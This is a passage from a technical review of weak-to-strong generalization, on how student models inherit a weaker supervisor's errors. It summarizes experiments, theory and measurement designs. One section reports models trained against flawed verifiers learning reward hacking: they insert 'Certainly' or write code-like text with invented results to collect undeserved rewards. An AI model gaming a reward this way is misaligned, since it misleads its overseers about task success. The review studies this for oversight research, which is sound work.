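Burns and colleagues ran three sets of experiments on error structure. In the simplest, they made sure that the student could simulate its supervisor perfectly. They recorded the internal activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a dataset of science questions, each with a proposed answer to judge as correct or incorrect. The activations for each item gave a list of numbers, or features, and all the models in the experiment were linear classifiers trained on these features.

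Each supervisor received only the first k features, with a different k for each, while the student received all of them. A student can reproduce any such supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features no weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 items with correct labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the student with yes/no answers, not probabilities.

The researchers compared three kinds of weak labels:

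- With labels from the supervisors, the students improved little on the supervisors' accuracy. Their agreement with the supervisors on test items was well above that accuracy.
- With correct labels randomly flipped to match the supervisors' accuracy, the students became much more accurate than their labels.
- With labels from the supervisor that saw 300 features, plus various amounts of random flipping, the students recovered roughly the accuracy of that supervisor before the flipping.

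SciQ is a two-answer task here, so these results also say something about error agreement. When a student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor, the earlier formula reduces to

Ae = ½ + ½ × (agreement − w) ÷ (1 − w)

where w is the supervisor's accuracy. For example, if both are right 70% of the time and agree on 90% of items, error agreement is about 83%. The students in the first condition must have repeated well over half of their supervisors' mistakes. They did not reach 100% agreement, probably because they had limited data and because the training method slightly discouraged large weights.

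The mixed condition is the most informative because the same student removed one kind of error and kept the other. It also helps explain why adding random noise to real weak labels did not make GPT-4-family students more accurate in the end. They could average out the added noise, but the supervisor's own pattern of errors remained.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) derives the same split for tasks with numerical answers and a linear student. The student has d features and n labelled items. The teacher's labels contain random noise with variance τ² and a systematic error δ, which is the difference between the teacher's weights and the true ones. The student's expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum is

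δᵀΣδ + τ²·d ÷ (n − d − 1)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Only the second term depends on the amount of data. Suppose the first term is 0.05, τ² is 1 and d is 100. With 1,101 items, the noise adds 0.10, for a total of 0.15. With 10,101 items it adds 0.01, for a total of 0.06. No amount of data brings the total below 0.05.

The SciQ experiment uses one dataset and one model's activations. Its supervisors and students also share the same features, unlike real ones. A small language model's mistakes may depend on features that a larger model doesn't represent.

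### Six error structures at the same error rate

In the next experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned full language models on several datasets. For each dataset, they took a real weak supervisor's mistakes, then flipped correct labels to make five more sets of labels with exactly the same error rate. The table describes each set and how a control student trained on ground truth should behave on the mislabelled items.

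| Labels | Which ones are wrong | Expected error agreement of a truth-trained control |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | The small model's own mistakes | High, because hard items are hard for both |
| Random | Random items | About the control's overall error rate |
| Longest prompt | The longest items, in characters | Depends on whether long items are harder |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest items | Depends on whether short items are harder |
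| Ceiling model unsure | Items on which the truth-trained model is least confident | High, because the control is often wrong there |
| Ceiling model confidently right | Items the truth-trained model gets right with most confidence | Close to zero |

PGR varied widely between the label sets on the same dataset. Because every set had the same accuracy, the error rate alone can't predict how far a student will surpass its labels.

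The researchers also tracked how often student and supervisor agreed during training on three datasets. With a real weak supervisor, the student often improved at first and only later began to learn the errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, it learned them much faster. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training. This supports the idea that a student learns an error sooner when the rule behind it is simpler.

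PGR is a poor measure for comparing these structures, however, because it also depends on how well the student could already answer the mislabelled items. The running example has 1,000 items, 300 wrong labels and a ceiling of 90%. Suppose all 100 of the ceiling model's mistakes are among the 300 items where its confidence is lowest, and the student identifies the mislabelled group and reverses its own answers there.

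| | Ceiling model unsure | Ceiling model confidently right |
|---|---|---|
| Control repeats the wrong label | 100 of 300 (33%) | 0 of 300 |
| Student repeats the wrong label | 200 of 300 (67%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| Student's accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| PGR | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The student behaves the same way in both columns, but the PGRs differ by a full point. In the first column, reversing the student's answers corrects the 100 items it would have got wrong. A reader who saw only the PGRs might conclude that errors on confident items are much easier to simulate.

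*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves, gives a related reason to record where the errors fall. Two sources of labels with the same error rate can affect training differently. Errors on items that the model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes, while errors unrelated to the input can leave the best solution unchanged even when they are common.

A rule that plants errors by prompt length also selects for difficulty, possibly in a different direction on each dataset, because long questions may be harder or easier than short ones. When Burns and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier, it tended to rate longer questions as harder. They suspected that some of those questions were easier for small models because they supplied more context.

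### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt saying that someone thought the item was correct, or incorrect, and asking for the student's opinion. The stated view was always the weak supervisor's answer, so the student could match its training labels by repeating that view, without judging the item.

| Training | Average PGR with the answer in the prompt | Approximate PGR on the original tasks |
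|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.2 |
| With the confidence loss | 0.046 ± 0.108 | 0.8 |

Students trained in the ordinary way were almost exactly as accurate as their supervisors, probably because they repeated the answer in the prompt. PGR can't confirm this because it measures only the net gain, but nothing in the design would make corrections and new mistakes cancel out on task after task.

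The confidence loss had recovered most of the gap on the original tasks but almost none of it here. It still did clearly better than ordinary training on several tasks, which is why its results vary so much. An experimenter who tested a remedy for copying only on errors that are hard to simulate could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works. The same test could also underestimate a remedy. Burns and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay and dropout, which did not help in the main experiments, may matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well.

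This test would be more informative if it included a control student trained on ground truth with the same sentence in its prompts, to show how much the sentence affects a model that wasn't trained to follow it. The experimenter could also change the stated opinion on the held-out items and count how many of the student's answers change with it. The answers will change if the student reads them from the prompt, but not if it just happens to share the supervisor's errors.

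The three sets of experiments make a good case that students copy more when errors are easier to simulate. The evidence is better at the extremes, where the errors are either random or designed so that the student can simulate them or read them from the prompt. For the structures in between, the researchers did not measure how predictable each one was for each student, so the order from easiest to hardest to simulate is not established. The models all come from one family, and the published results are mostly PGRs and overall agreement, without error agreement for each structure.

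### Random errors and imitation annotators before 2023

Researchers were asking whether patterned errors do more harm than random ones before weak-to-strong training existed. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. To imitate a human annotator whose mistakes depend on the image, they trained a network to 90% accuracy and used its predictions as labels. To make random errors, they gave each correct label a 10% chance of being replaced by a class drawn at random from all ten. The draw sometimes returned the original class, so about 9% of these labels were wrong.

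They trained a network on a large number of images with these flawed labels, and then trained a final model on a small number with correct labels. Their measure was how quickly the error fell as they added correct labels, given by the exponent γ in

error ≈ C ÷ n^γ

where n is the number of correct labels and C is a constant. The number of flawed labels grew with the square of n. The exponent was 0.97 with the imitation annotator and 0.81 with random errors, compared with about 0.45 without any flawed labels. Ten times as many correct labels would therefore divide the error by about 9.3, 6.5 and 2.8 respectively.

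Training on patterned errors worked no worse here than training on random ones, and possibly better. This doesn't contradict the SciQ result, because the final training on correct labels gave the model a chance to unlearn the annotator's error patterns. In weak-to-strong training, the student gets no such correction.

Random errors also imitate human errors poorly. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) trained models to act as human raters and compared their labels on CIFAR-10 with those of real people. It also tested random flips, and flips that matched how often raters confused one class with another but ignored the individual image. The models' labels were closer to the human ones than either kind of flip at low, medium and high error rates. Studies that use planted errors to learn about human supervisors should therefore include labels from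 a real model as well as errors generated by artificial rules.

### Planted errors in recent studies

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, planted errors in the training data of Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters. Laya picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. After training on the original 2,818 rows, which a language model had written and labelled, it scored 86.9% on 1,065 held-out items.

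| Planted errors | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, random wrong option | −0.2 points |
| 20%, random wrong option | −3.4 points |
| 40%, random wrong option | −8.7 points |
| 20%, always the same wrong option for each correct option | −7.4 points |

For the last row, the researchers chose the wrong option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the correct one. These errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate, and nearly as much as random errors at twice the rate.

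The comparison changes two things at once. It concentrates the wrong labels on a single option, and it uses an option that is easy to confuse with the right one. Khan and Misri note that they did not run the condition that would separate these effects, in which the wrong option is fixed but chosen at random. They also chose the confusable options by looking at held-out items, which could exaggerate the harm, and ran each noisy condition only once. The experiment measures accuracy but does not directly measure error agreement.

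Still, errors like these do occur. When a model from another family labelled the held-out items, its label differed from the original on 33 multiple-choice items, and on 16 of those it chose the confusable option. In every run with planted errors, Laya's average confidence fell below its accuracy. This should happen when a model is trained on partly random labels, because the wrong labels lower its confidence even on items it can answer correctly.

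Concentrating errors on one wrong option matters most when the error rate is high. Suppose 60% of the labels for a four-option question type are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, each gets 20% of the labels and the correct answer gets 40%, so a student that follows the most common label is right. If the errors all fall on one option, that option gets 60% and the same student is wrong. Experimenters who want to vary only the simplicity of the error rule should use two-answer tasks or keep the distribution over wrong options the same for every rule.

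*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) separates predictability from other kinds of simplicity more carefully, although its experiment has no supervisor or pretrained student. Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the most useful version, the family of possible errors stayed the same and only the method for picking one changed. The table gives results for models of 474 million parameters. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data would score about 50% in the middle column.

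| How the training text picks the wrong answer | Correct answer's share against every possible wrong answer | Correct answer's share against the wrong answer picked |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | – |
| From a table, using one digit of the problem | 43.4% | 65.1% |
| From the table, using the sum of two digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| From the table, using the sum of three digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
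| By a calculation on all the numbers, which the models failed to learn | 54.8% | 92.9% |

As the choice of wrong answer became harder to predict, the models gave that answer less probability relative to the correct one. The values in the fourth row are close to those in the last, so a rule that uses three digits was already nearly as hard to learn as one that no model learned. Krestnikov warns that a share below 50% in the middle column may partly reflect lower confidence in the correct answer. In every row, the models still preferred the correct answer to the wrong one in the text.

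Krestnikov also tried to grade simplicity by the length of the rule. One set of models learned a false multiplication rule that added a number from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If models resisted longer rules more, the correct answer's share should have risen with the size of the table, but in the largest of these models it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, from the smallest table to the largest. So the experimenter can't assume that a longer rule is harder to copy, and needs to measure how well the student can predict it.

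### Errors that a model can trigger

Similar effects appear in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and a program called a verifier rewards the correct ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems. The errors depended on what the model wrote, so the model could learn to trigger them, which a student learning from fixed labels can't do. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved in one attempt after training.

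| Planted error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

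Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems, so the "python" rule left them far worse than they started. They learned to write code-like text with an invented result because the verifier rewarded it. Under the "Certainly" rule, they mostly put the word in front of otherwise sound reasoning.

The same "python" rule had no effect on another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because that model never wrote the word during training and so never received the undeserved reward. Simulation difficulty therefore depends on the student, since a rule can only mislead a model that comes across it.

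Egashira and colleagues also found that systematic errors can act like random noise. When the verifier accepted wrong answers of a certain length, the models had trouble producing answers of that length, and in most settings the errors only slowed training. The error rate at the start of training also predicted the outcome poorly. Accepting near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, rewarded fewer wrong answers than accepting both, but led to worse results.

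The rule's reliability also mattered. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80% of the time instead of always, training slowed a great deal but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the rule. This resembles the threshold in partly reliable labels, but the mechanism is different because training here compares the rewards of the model's own attempts.

Other researchers have planted errors in generated lists and in SQL database queries, where a student can copy part of a mistake.

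### Errors that follow a feature of the data

An experimenter can also influence which errors a real supervisor makes without flipping any labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study supervisors trained on unbalanced data, in which one group of items was rare. Such a supervisor tends to rely on a feature that works for the common group but fails for the rare one, so the experimenter knows roughly which items it will get wrong.

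Their theory predicts that, given enough weak labels, the student will surpass the supervisor if the rare group's share of the supervisor's training data (η_ℓ) equals its share of the student's (η_u). The gain shrinks as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. If the group makes up 10% of the supervisor's data, raising its share of the student's data from 30% to 50% quadruples the squared difference, from 0.04 to 0.16. Experiments on standard test sets for such misleading features agreed with the theory.

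When planting errors, the experimenter should hold constant both the error rate and the mixture of items. Otherwise, a student may do badly because its training data contain a different mixture from its supervisor's, and the result will look like an effect of the error rule.

### A design for grading simplicity

The existing studies vary difficulty, subject matter or the number of wrong answers along with the rule. An experimenter can avoid this by adding a random five-digit item number to every prompt in a yes/no task and using its digits to decide which labels to flip.

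| Level | The label is wrong when |
|---|---|
| 1 | A random draw says so, and the prompt also states the planted label |
| 2 | The last digit of the item number is 0, 1 or 2 |
| 3 | The last digit is 0, 1 or 2 and the digit before it is even, or the last digit is 3, 4 or 5 and the digit before it is odd |
| 4 | The sum of the last two digits ends in 0, 1 or 2 |
| 5 | The sum of the last three digits ends in 0, 1 or 2 |
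| 6 | A random draw says so |

Each level makes about 30% of the labels wrong. Because the item numbers are random, the errors at every level are equally likely to fall on long or short items, and on hard or easy ones. A control student trained on ground truth, with item numbers in its prompts, should therefore have the same error agreement at every level, apart from sampling error. Level 1 needs its own control, with stated labels in the prompts.

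The order of the levels is only a guess. The check in step 4 measures how hard each level actually is to simulate, and the experimenter should run it separately for each student size. If levels 4 and 5 both score 50%, as Krestnikov's results suggest they might for some models, they are no different from random errors for that student, and the experimenter should add easier rules between levels 2 and 4.

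A modest version might use three student sizes from one model family, with three random seeds each. This would require 54 students, 18 checks, and 18 controls if level 1 has its own controls. A set of 5,000 held-out items would include about 1,500 planted mistakes, so the standard error of each error agreement would be at most 1.3 percentage points. Saving the students at several training steps would show whether they pick up easier rules earlier, as students did with prompt length in the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

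The main plot would show excess error agreement against simulation difficulty, with one line per student size. If the lines coincide, size affects copying only through how well the student can predict the errors. If larger students copy less at the same simulation difficulty, some other factor must be reducing their copying, perhaps a stronger initial tendency to give correct answers. A student that passes the check for a rule but still answers truthfully after training on the labels would be especially interesting, because it could have learned the pattern but didn't.

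Item numbers have little to do with natural mistakes, so a second set of rules should use features such as prompt length, negation or topic. These features can be related to difficulty, so the experimenter has to balance it deliberately. Burns and colleagues train a series of models of increasing size on ground truth and define an item's difficulty as the smallest size at and above which every model answers the item correctly. The experimenter can group items by this measure and flip the labels of the longest 30% in each group, so that the flipped items are no harder on average than the rest.

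The same method gives a better comparison for a real supervisor's errors. At each difficulty level, the experimenter flips as many randomly chosen labels as the supervisor got wrong. The two sets of labels then have the same number of errors at each level, but only the supervisor's set has the supervisor's pattern of errors.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provides 12 yes/no datasets with a difficulty score for every item and both correct and systematically false labels. An experimenter could mix the two sets of labels to reach any error rate, and choose which items get false labels by item number, by difficulty or at random.

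## Estimating before training which errors a student will pick up

The check for simulation difficulty predicts copying by fine-tuning a copy of the student, which takes about as much compute as training the student. Theorists have tried to predict copying from the two models and the supervisor's answers alone. Most of their work concerns a simpler problem, in which answers are numbers and error is the average squared difference between a model's answers and the correct ones.

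### The part of an error that a student can represent

Suppose every item has three features, u, z and v, each independently set to +1 or −1 at random. The correct answer is u. The student can give any answer of the form a·u + b·z, but it does not represent v, which might stand for a quirk of the smaller model.

Supervisor C answers u + 2z + v, so its error is 2z + v. With unlimited labels from C, the student learns the a and b that bring its answers closest to C's on average, which gives u + 2z. Whatever u and z are, v is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so no choice of a and b can predict it. The student therefore copies the 2z part of C's error but not v. Mathematicians call this a projection because the student learns the function closest to the supervisor's among all those it can represent.

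Supervisor D answers u + z + 2v, and by the same reasoning its student learns u + z. The table gives each model's answer minus the correct one.

| z | v | Supervisor C | C's student | Supervisor D | D's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Average squared error | | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

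Supervisors C and D are equally accurate, but C's student has four times the error of D's because the student can represent 4 of C's 5 units of squared error and only 1 of D's 5. On half of the items, C's student is further from the truth than C is, so a student can inherit an error without copying its supervisor's answer on every item.

The same split works for any supervisor. Write y for the correct answer, g for the supervisor's answer, s for the student's and E for the average over items. The supervisor's error is g − y = d_in + d_out, where d_in is the closest the student can come to representing the error and d_out is the remainder. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their squares add up:

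E[(g − y)²] = E[d_in²] + E[d_out²]

If the student can represent the correct answers, it learns s = y + d_in, and its own error is E[d_in²].

### Why the gain equals the remaining disagreement

Subtracting the student's answer from the supervisor's leaves g − s = d_out. The student's gain over its supervisor is therefore

E[(g − y)²] − E[(s − y)²] = E[d_out²] = E[(g − s)²]

The last quantity is the misfit, the average squared difference between the supervisor's answers and the trained student's. It is 1 for supervisor C and 4 for supervisor D. Under these assumptions, when the student's answers differ from the supervisor's, they are on average closer to the truth.

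Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved a more general version in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They showed that the gain is at least as large as the misfit whenever the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. All linear functions of a fixed list of features form such a set.

The proof treats y, g and s as the corners of a triangle. The student s is the point in the set nearest to g, and y is also in the set. If the angle at s were less than 90 degrees, a small step from s towards y would bring the student closer to g, so s would not be the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, which means the squared distance from g to y is at least the sum of the student's error (the squared distance from s to y) and the misfit (the squared distance from g to s).

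Charikar and colleagues tested the result by predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student was a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were two-layer models with much less pretraining. They trained only a final linear layer on the task. The gains closely matched the misfits on all three datasets.

The theorem also gives an upper limit on the student's error, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. On one dataset the researchers trained a student for each of eight supervisors, and the student with the lowest limit also had the lowest true error. But its true error was 1.07, above its limit of 0.90. The exact theorem assumes unlimited labels and a student that can represent the truth, and neither held here.

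A large misfit can also mean that the student is less accurate than its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the weaker one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost relative to its supervisor. The same thing happened without swapping the models' roles when they cut the pretraining data sharply, because the eight-layer network then ended up with worse features than the two-layer one.

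### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

An experimenter can measure the misfit without knowing the correct answers, by comparing the two models' answers to the same items. If the student can represent the truth, this comparison also shows how much it gained over its supervisor.

However, the misfit does not reveal the inherited error. If the correct answer were u + 2z and supervisor C still answered u + 2z + v, C's error would be 1 and its student would be perfect, but the misfit would still be 1.

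The situation is worse when the student cannot fully represent the truth. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives the general formulas for a student that learns by projection. Let A be the error that the student would have after training on correct labels, which corresponds to the strong ceiling. Then

student's error = A + E[d_in²]

gain = E[d_out²] − A

The paper gives an example where the supervisors' error is 5 and A is 2. If the student can represent 1 of the 5, its error is 3. If it can represent 4, its error is 6, which is greater than its supervisors' error. Depending on the split, the student's error can be anywhere from 2 to 7.

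The paper also constructs two worlds that nobody could tell apart without correct answers. The features are again u, z and v, and the student can use only u and z. In both worlds, supervisor J answers 2u + z + v and supervisor K answers −2u + z − v, and their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z. The correct answer is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

| Correct answer | J's error | J's student | K's error | K's student |
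|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

The items, the supervisors' answers and the students' answers are identical in the two worlds, and so is every measure of agreement between the four models. Yet J's student is worse than J in one world and better in the other. In at least one of the worlds, a method without correct answers will therefore be wrong at least half the time about whether J's student beats J, however many items it uses. Such a method also can't determine the best mixture of supervisors, which gives J a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other.

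A few correct labels would settle the matter. For any supervisor and student,

gain = E[g²] − E[s²] − 2·E[y·(g − s)]

The first two averages can be computed from the models' answers alone, and for supervisor J they are 6 and 5. The last average requires the correct answers. It is 1 in one world and −1 in the other, so the gain is −1 or 3. In this example, one correctly labelled item is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because y·(g − s) is positive for every item in one world and negative for every item in the other.

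Real answers are noisier, and the number of labels needed depends on how many separate averages the experimenter has to estimate. Choosing a mixture of m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 averages, no matter how many features the student has. In the paper's simulations, the experimenter had to decide for every supervisor at once whether its student would beat it, with a 10% chance of making any mistake. When the averages were unrelated to one another, the experimenter needed 175 correct labels for two supervisors and 749 for 256 supervisors. When the averages were all the same, about 100 labels were enough for any number of supervisors.

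These label counts don't include the compute needed for the students. The formula uses each trained student's answers, which take little compute to get from a linear model and a lot to get from a language model.

### Errors that a student learns first

The projection describes a student that has finished learning from unlimited labels. Before that point, a student has learned some features of its supervisor's answers and barely begun to learn others.

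Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, use a formula for this in a very wide network that adjusts only its last layer. After training time t, the student has learned this share of the supervisor's answer along a given feature:

1 − e^(−ψt)

where ψ is the feature's strength, roughly how much the network's activations vary along it. Suppose the correct answer lies along a feature with ψ = 1, and the supervisor's whole error, with a squared size of 4, lies along one with ψ = 0.01.

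| | t = 5 | t = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Share learned along the strong feature | 99% | 100% |
| Share learned along the weak feature | 5% | 99% |
| Student's squared error | 0.01 | 3.95 |

The student can represent the whole error and, given enough time, learns nearly all of it. If training stops at t = 5, the student has learned the task and almost none of the error. Stopping early doesn't help when the error lies along a strong feature, because the student then learns the error as quickly as the task.

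Oliveira and Paquette show that their student would reproduce its supervisor exactly if training never stopped, and that early stopping can reduce the student's error only to a certain limit. When the correct answers have an average square of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 cannot produce a student with an error below 0.01. Students come within a constant factor of that limit when the task has a single level of complexity. When a task mixes levels, its parts can need different stopping times, and the gain may be smaller. The supervisor in this analysis errs only because its network is too narrow, and the formulas rest on an approximation that closely matched the researchers' simulations.

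Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyse linear models that see each example once. The student inherits the supervisor's error in full along the features it has learned, but only a small part of it along the remaining features. In their simulations, the student did best partway through training.

The analysis also covers errors of omission. Suppose the correct answer is u + q and the supervisor has no feature for q, so it answers u. A student with features for both will learn to answer u and ignore q, even with unlimited labels, because its training labels don't depend on q. The misfit is zero, and the student inherits the entire error.

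Wu and colleagues prove that a student given enough weak labels will outperform its supervisor, but their proof assumes that both models can represent the whole task and that the task depends on few features. Under these assumptions, the supervisor's errors are only noise from its limited training. A small model supervising a much larger one may well also make errors of omission, which are harder to filter out.

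### Why didn't larger students copy more?

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors. Taken literally, the projection account predicts the opposite, because larger models can presumably represent more functions. If a student can represent every function, none lies outside its range, so d_out is zero and the student inherits every error.

Later, smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) uses the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise three larger versions on four datasets, training only the final classifier. Larger students had higher misfit with the supervisor and lower test loss, even though they give the classifier more features with which to imitate the supervisor.

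A student may avoid some of its supervisor's errors because the larger model's extra features may represent the task rather than the smaller model's quirks. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* illustrates this with an invented task. The student's main feature is the correct answer, while the supervisor's is a mixture of the correct answer and noise, with 60% of its variance coming from the correct answer. The supervisor's squared error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from answers that are systematically too small and 0.24 comes from the noise. The student copies only the systematic error, so its own squared error is 0.16.

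That student also fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the noise. It does this using many minor features that differ from item to item, so what it memorises doesn't affect its predictions on new items.

This explanation agrees with the linear-classifier experiment on SciQ, in which the students had every feature their supervisors used and copied most of their mistakes.

Limiting the number of weak labels can also keep a student from learning its supervisor's errors. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student and supervisor are linear models with the same features and training method, and both train until they fit their labels exactly. The student can still outperform the supervisor, but only if the number of weak labels is within a certain range. With too few labels it doesn't learn the task, and with too many it learns the supervisor's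 noise. When the student has more features than the supervisor, the amount of error it filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or features. If features are scarcer, the student outperforms the supervisor only above a certain size, and extra labels do no harm. A larger student does better in that case, as in the experiments, though the result is about accuracy, not agreement with the supervisor.

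Regularisation, which penalises large weights, is another possible explanation. Moniri and Hassani (2025) found in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can make up for a supervisor trained with too little of it. If the supervisor had the best amount or more, a student with the same kind of penalty could never outperform it. A student whose penalty suited the task better could outperform even a well-tuned supervisor, and they suggest that better pretraining might have a similar effect. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that, with a suitable penalty and enough features, a student's error can fall faster than its supervisor's as the amount of data grows.

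The order of learning matters in nonlinear models too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a small image network with one nonlinear layer, trained on labels from a linear network. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could make it worse.

Explanations based on the order of learning and limited data seem to fit the experiments of Burns and colleagues best, because their students' performance often peaked partway through training and stronger regularisation didn't clearly help.

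The theory explains why a large student need not copy its supervisor's mistakes, but it does not by itself predict that copying will fall as students grow. For that, a larger model's strongest features must also line up better with the truth and worse with a small model's mistakes. This is plausible for pretrained language models, but someone would have to measure it. Otherwise, one could make the theory fit either result by deciding afterward whether the student could have picked up the errors.

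An experimenter could test whether limited data protects larger students from copying mistakes by training students of several sizes on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 weak labels. If it does, the larger students' error agreement should rise towards that of smaller students as the number of labels increases. If agreement stays low, the mistakes are probably hard for the larger students to represent.

### Applying the theory to language models

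The misfit result does not carry over to accuracy, because not every disagreement with the supervisor is a correction. In the earlier realistic example, student A disagrees with its supervisor on 190 of 1,000 items and student B on 330, but both gain 50 correct answers over the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain* extends the result to other losses, including ones suited to probabilities, but its training objective differs from standard cross-entropy. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

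The theory also assumes that the student's features stay fixed while it learns how to weight them, but fine-tuning a whole language model changes the features. Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got much larger gains from full fine-tuning than from training only the last layer. In Moniri and Hassani's analysis of networks whose features do change, the student learns an easy, task-specific part from the supervisor and keeps a hard part that it knows from pretraining.

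Copying could also increase if the student's features change during training. Training on the wrong labels might lead the student to develop a feature that tracks an error it could not represent after pretraining. A linear analysis would predict that the student never copies that error. It is unclear how often this happens in real models, and it probably depends on how long training lasts.

### Estimates to make before training

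*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* offers a measure that requires no correct answers. The experimenter runs both pretrained models on the same unlabelled items and records their activations. The experimenter then uses the main components of each model's activations to calculate which patterns of answers the model could easily learn to produce across those items. The measure is the largest overlap between patterns that the student could easily learn and patterns that the supervisor could not.

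The researchers tested it by holding the student fixed and changing the supervisor.

| Student | Supervisors | What the training changed |
|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small models of molecules | Final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other text-embedding models | Final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

The measure correlated strongly with the trained student's error in all three settings, even where fine-tuning changed the whole model. Using it requires choices, such as how many components to keep, and part of the correlation may arise because students make fewer errors when their supervisors are good. Each setting had only one student, so the tests don't show whether the measure would predict the effect of student size.

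This doesn't contradict the example of the two indistinguishable worlds, because the measure assumes that the supervisor learned from correct labels and failed only where its features were inadequate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* finds that knowing this kind of thing about the supervisor's training reduces the ambiguity left by unlabelled data, but doesn't always eliminate it. The overlap indicates how much error the student could inherit, and correct labels are needed to measure how much of that error the supervisor actually makes.

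With correct labels, an experimenter can estimate the inherited share directly:

1. Record the pretrained student's activations on items with known answers.
2. For each item, subtract the correct answer (0 or 1) from the supervisor's probability of "yes".
3. On half of the items, fit a regularised linear model that predicts this difference from the activations.
4. On the other half, calculate what share of the squared difference the linear model explains.

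For a student with unlimited data, the result would be 80% for supervisor C and 20% for supervisor D. On yes/no tasks, the result needs a correction because an unsure supervisor gives probabilities close to 0.5. Its errors then depend on the correct answer in a way a good student can predict, even though they change none of the supervisor's top answers. To correct for this, the experimenter can shuffle the supervisor's answers among items with the same correct answer, as for the random-error control, then repeat the calculation and subtract the shuffled result.

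Two methods already described can also help. The CAPA similarity scores in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* can identify promising tasks. The simulation check takes a lot of compute, but it lets the student's features change as they would in real fine-tuning.

These estimates describe errors that the student could learn, but the actual error agreement also depends on how many labels the student sees, when training stops and what fine-tuning does to its features. The estimates also can't show which held-out mistakes the student will repeat, or how many of those a control would have made anyway. An experimenter with ten possible supervisors could use the estimates to rule out most of them before training students and controls for the two or three that remain.

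## Measuring copied mistakes in text and structured output

Most of the tasks described so far have a fixed set of answers, so two models make the same mistake when they choose the same wrong option. Models that write text rarely produce identical wrong outputs, and a model may make a mistake in one attempt and avoid it in the next. Experimenters therefore have to define what counts as the same mistake and measure how often each model makes it.

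### Same answer, same type or same place

Suppose the task is to mark the names in a passage that mentions the Bank of Scotland. The supervisor marks only "Scotland" and labels it an organisation. Whether a student has copied this mistake depends on the definition of copying.

| Student's mistake | Same answer | Same type | Same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks "Scotland" as an organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
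| Marks "Bank" as an organisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marks nothing | No | No | Yes |
| Gets this name right but cuts another organisation's name short | No | Yes | No |

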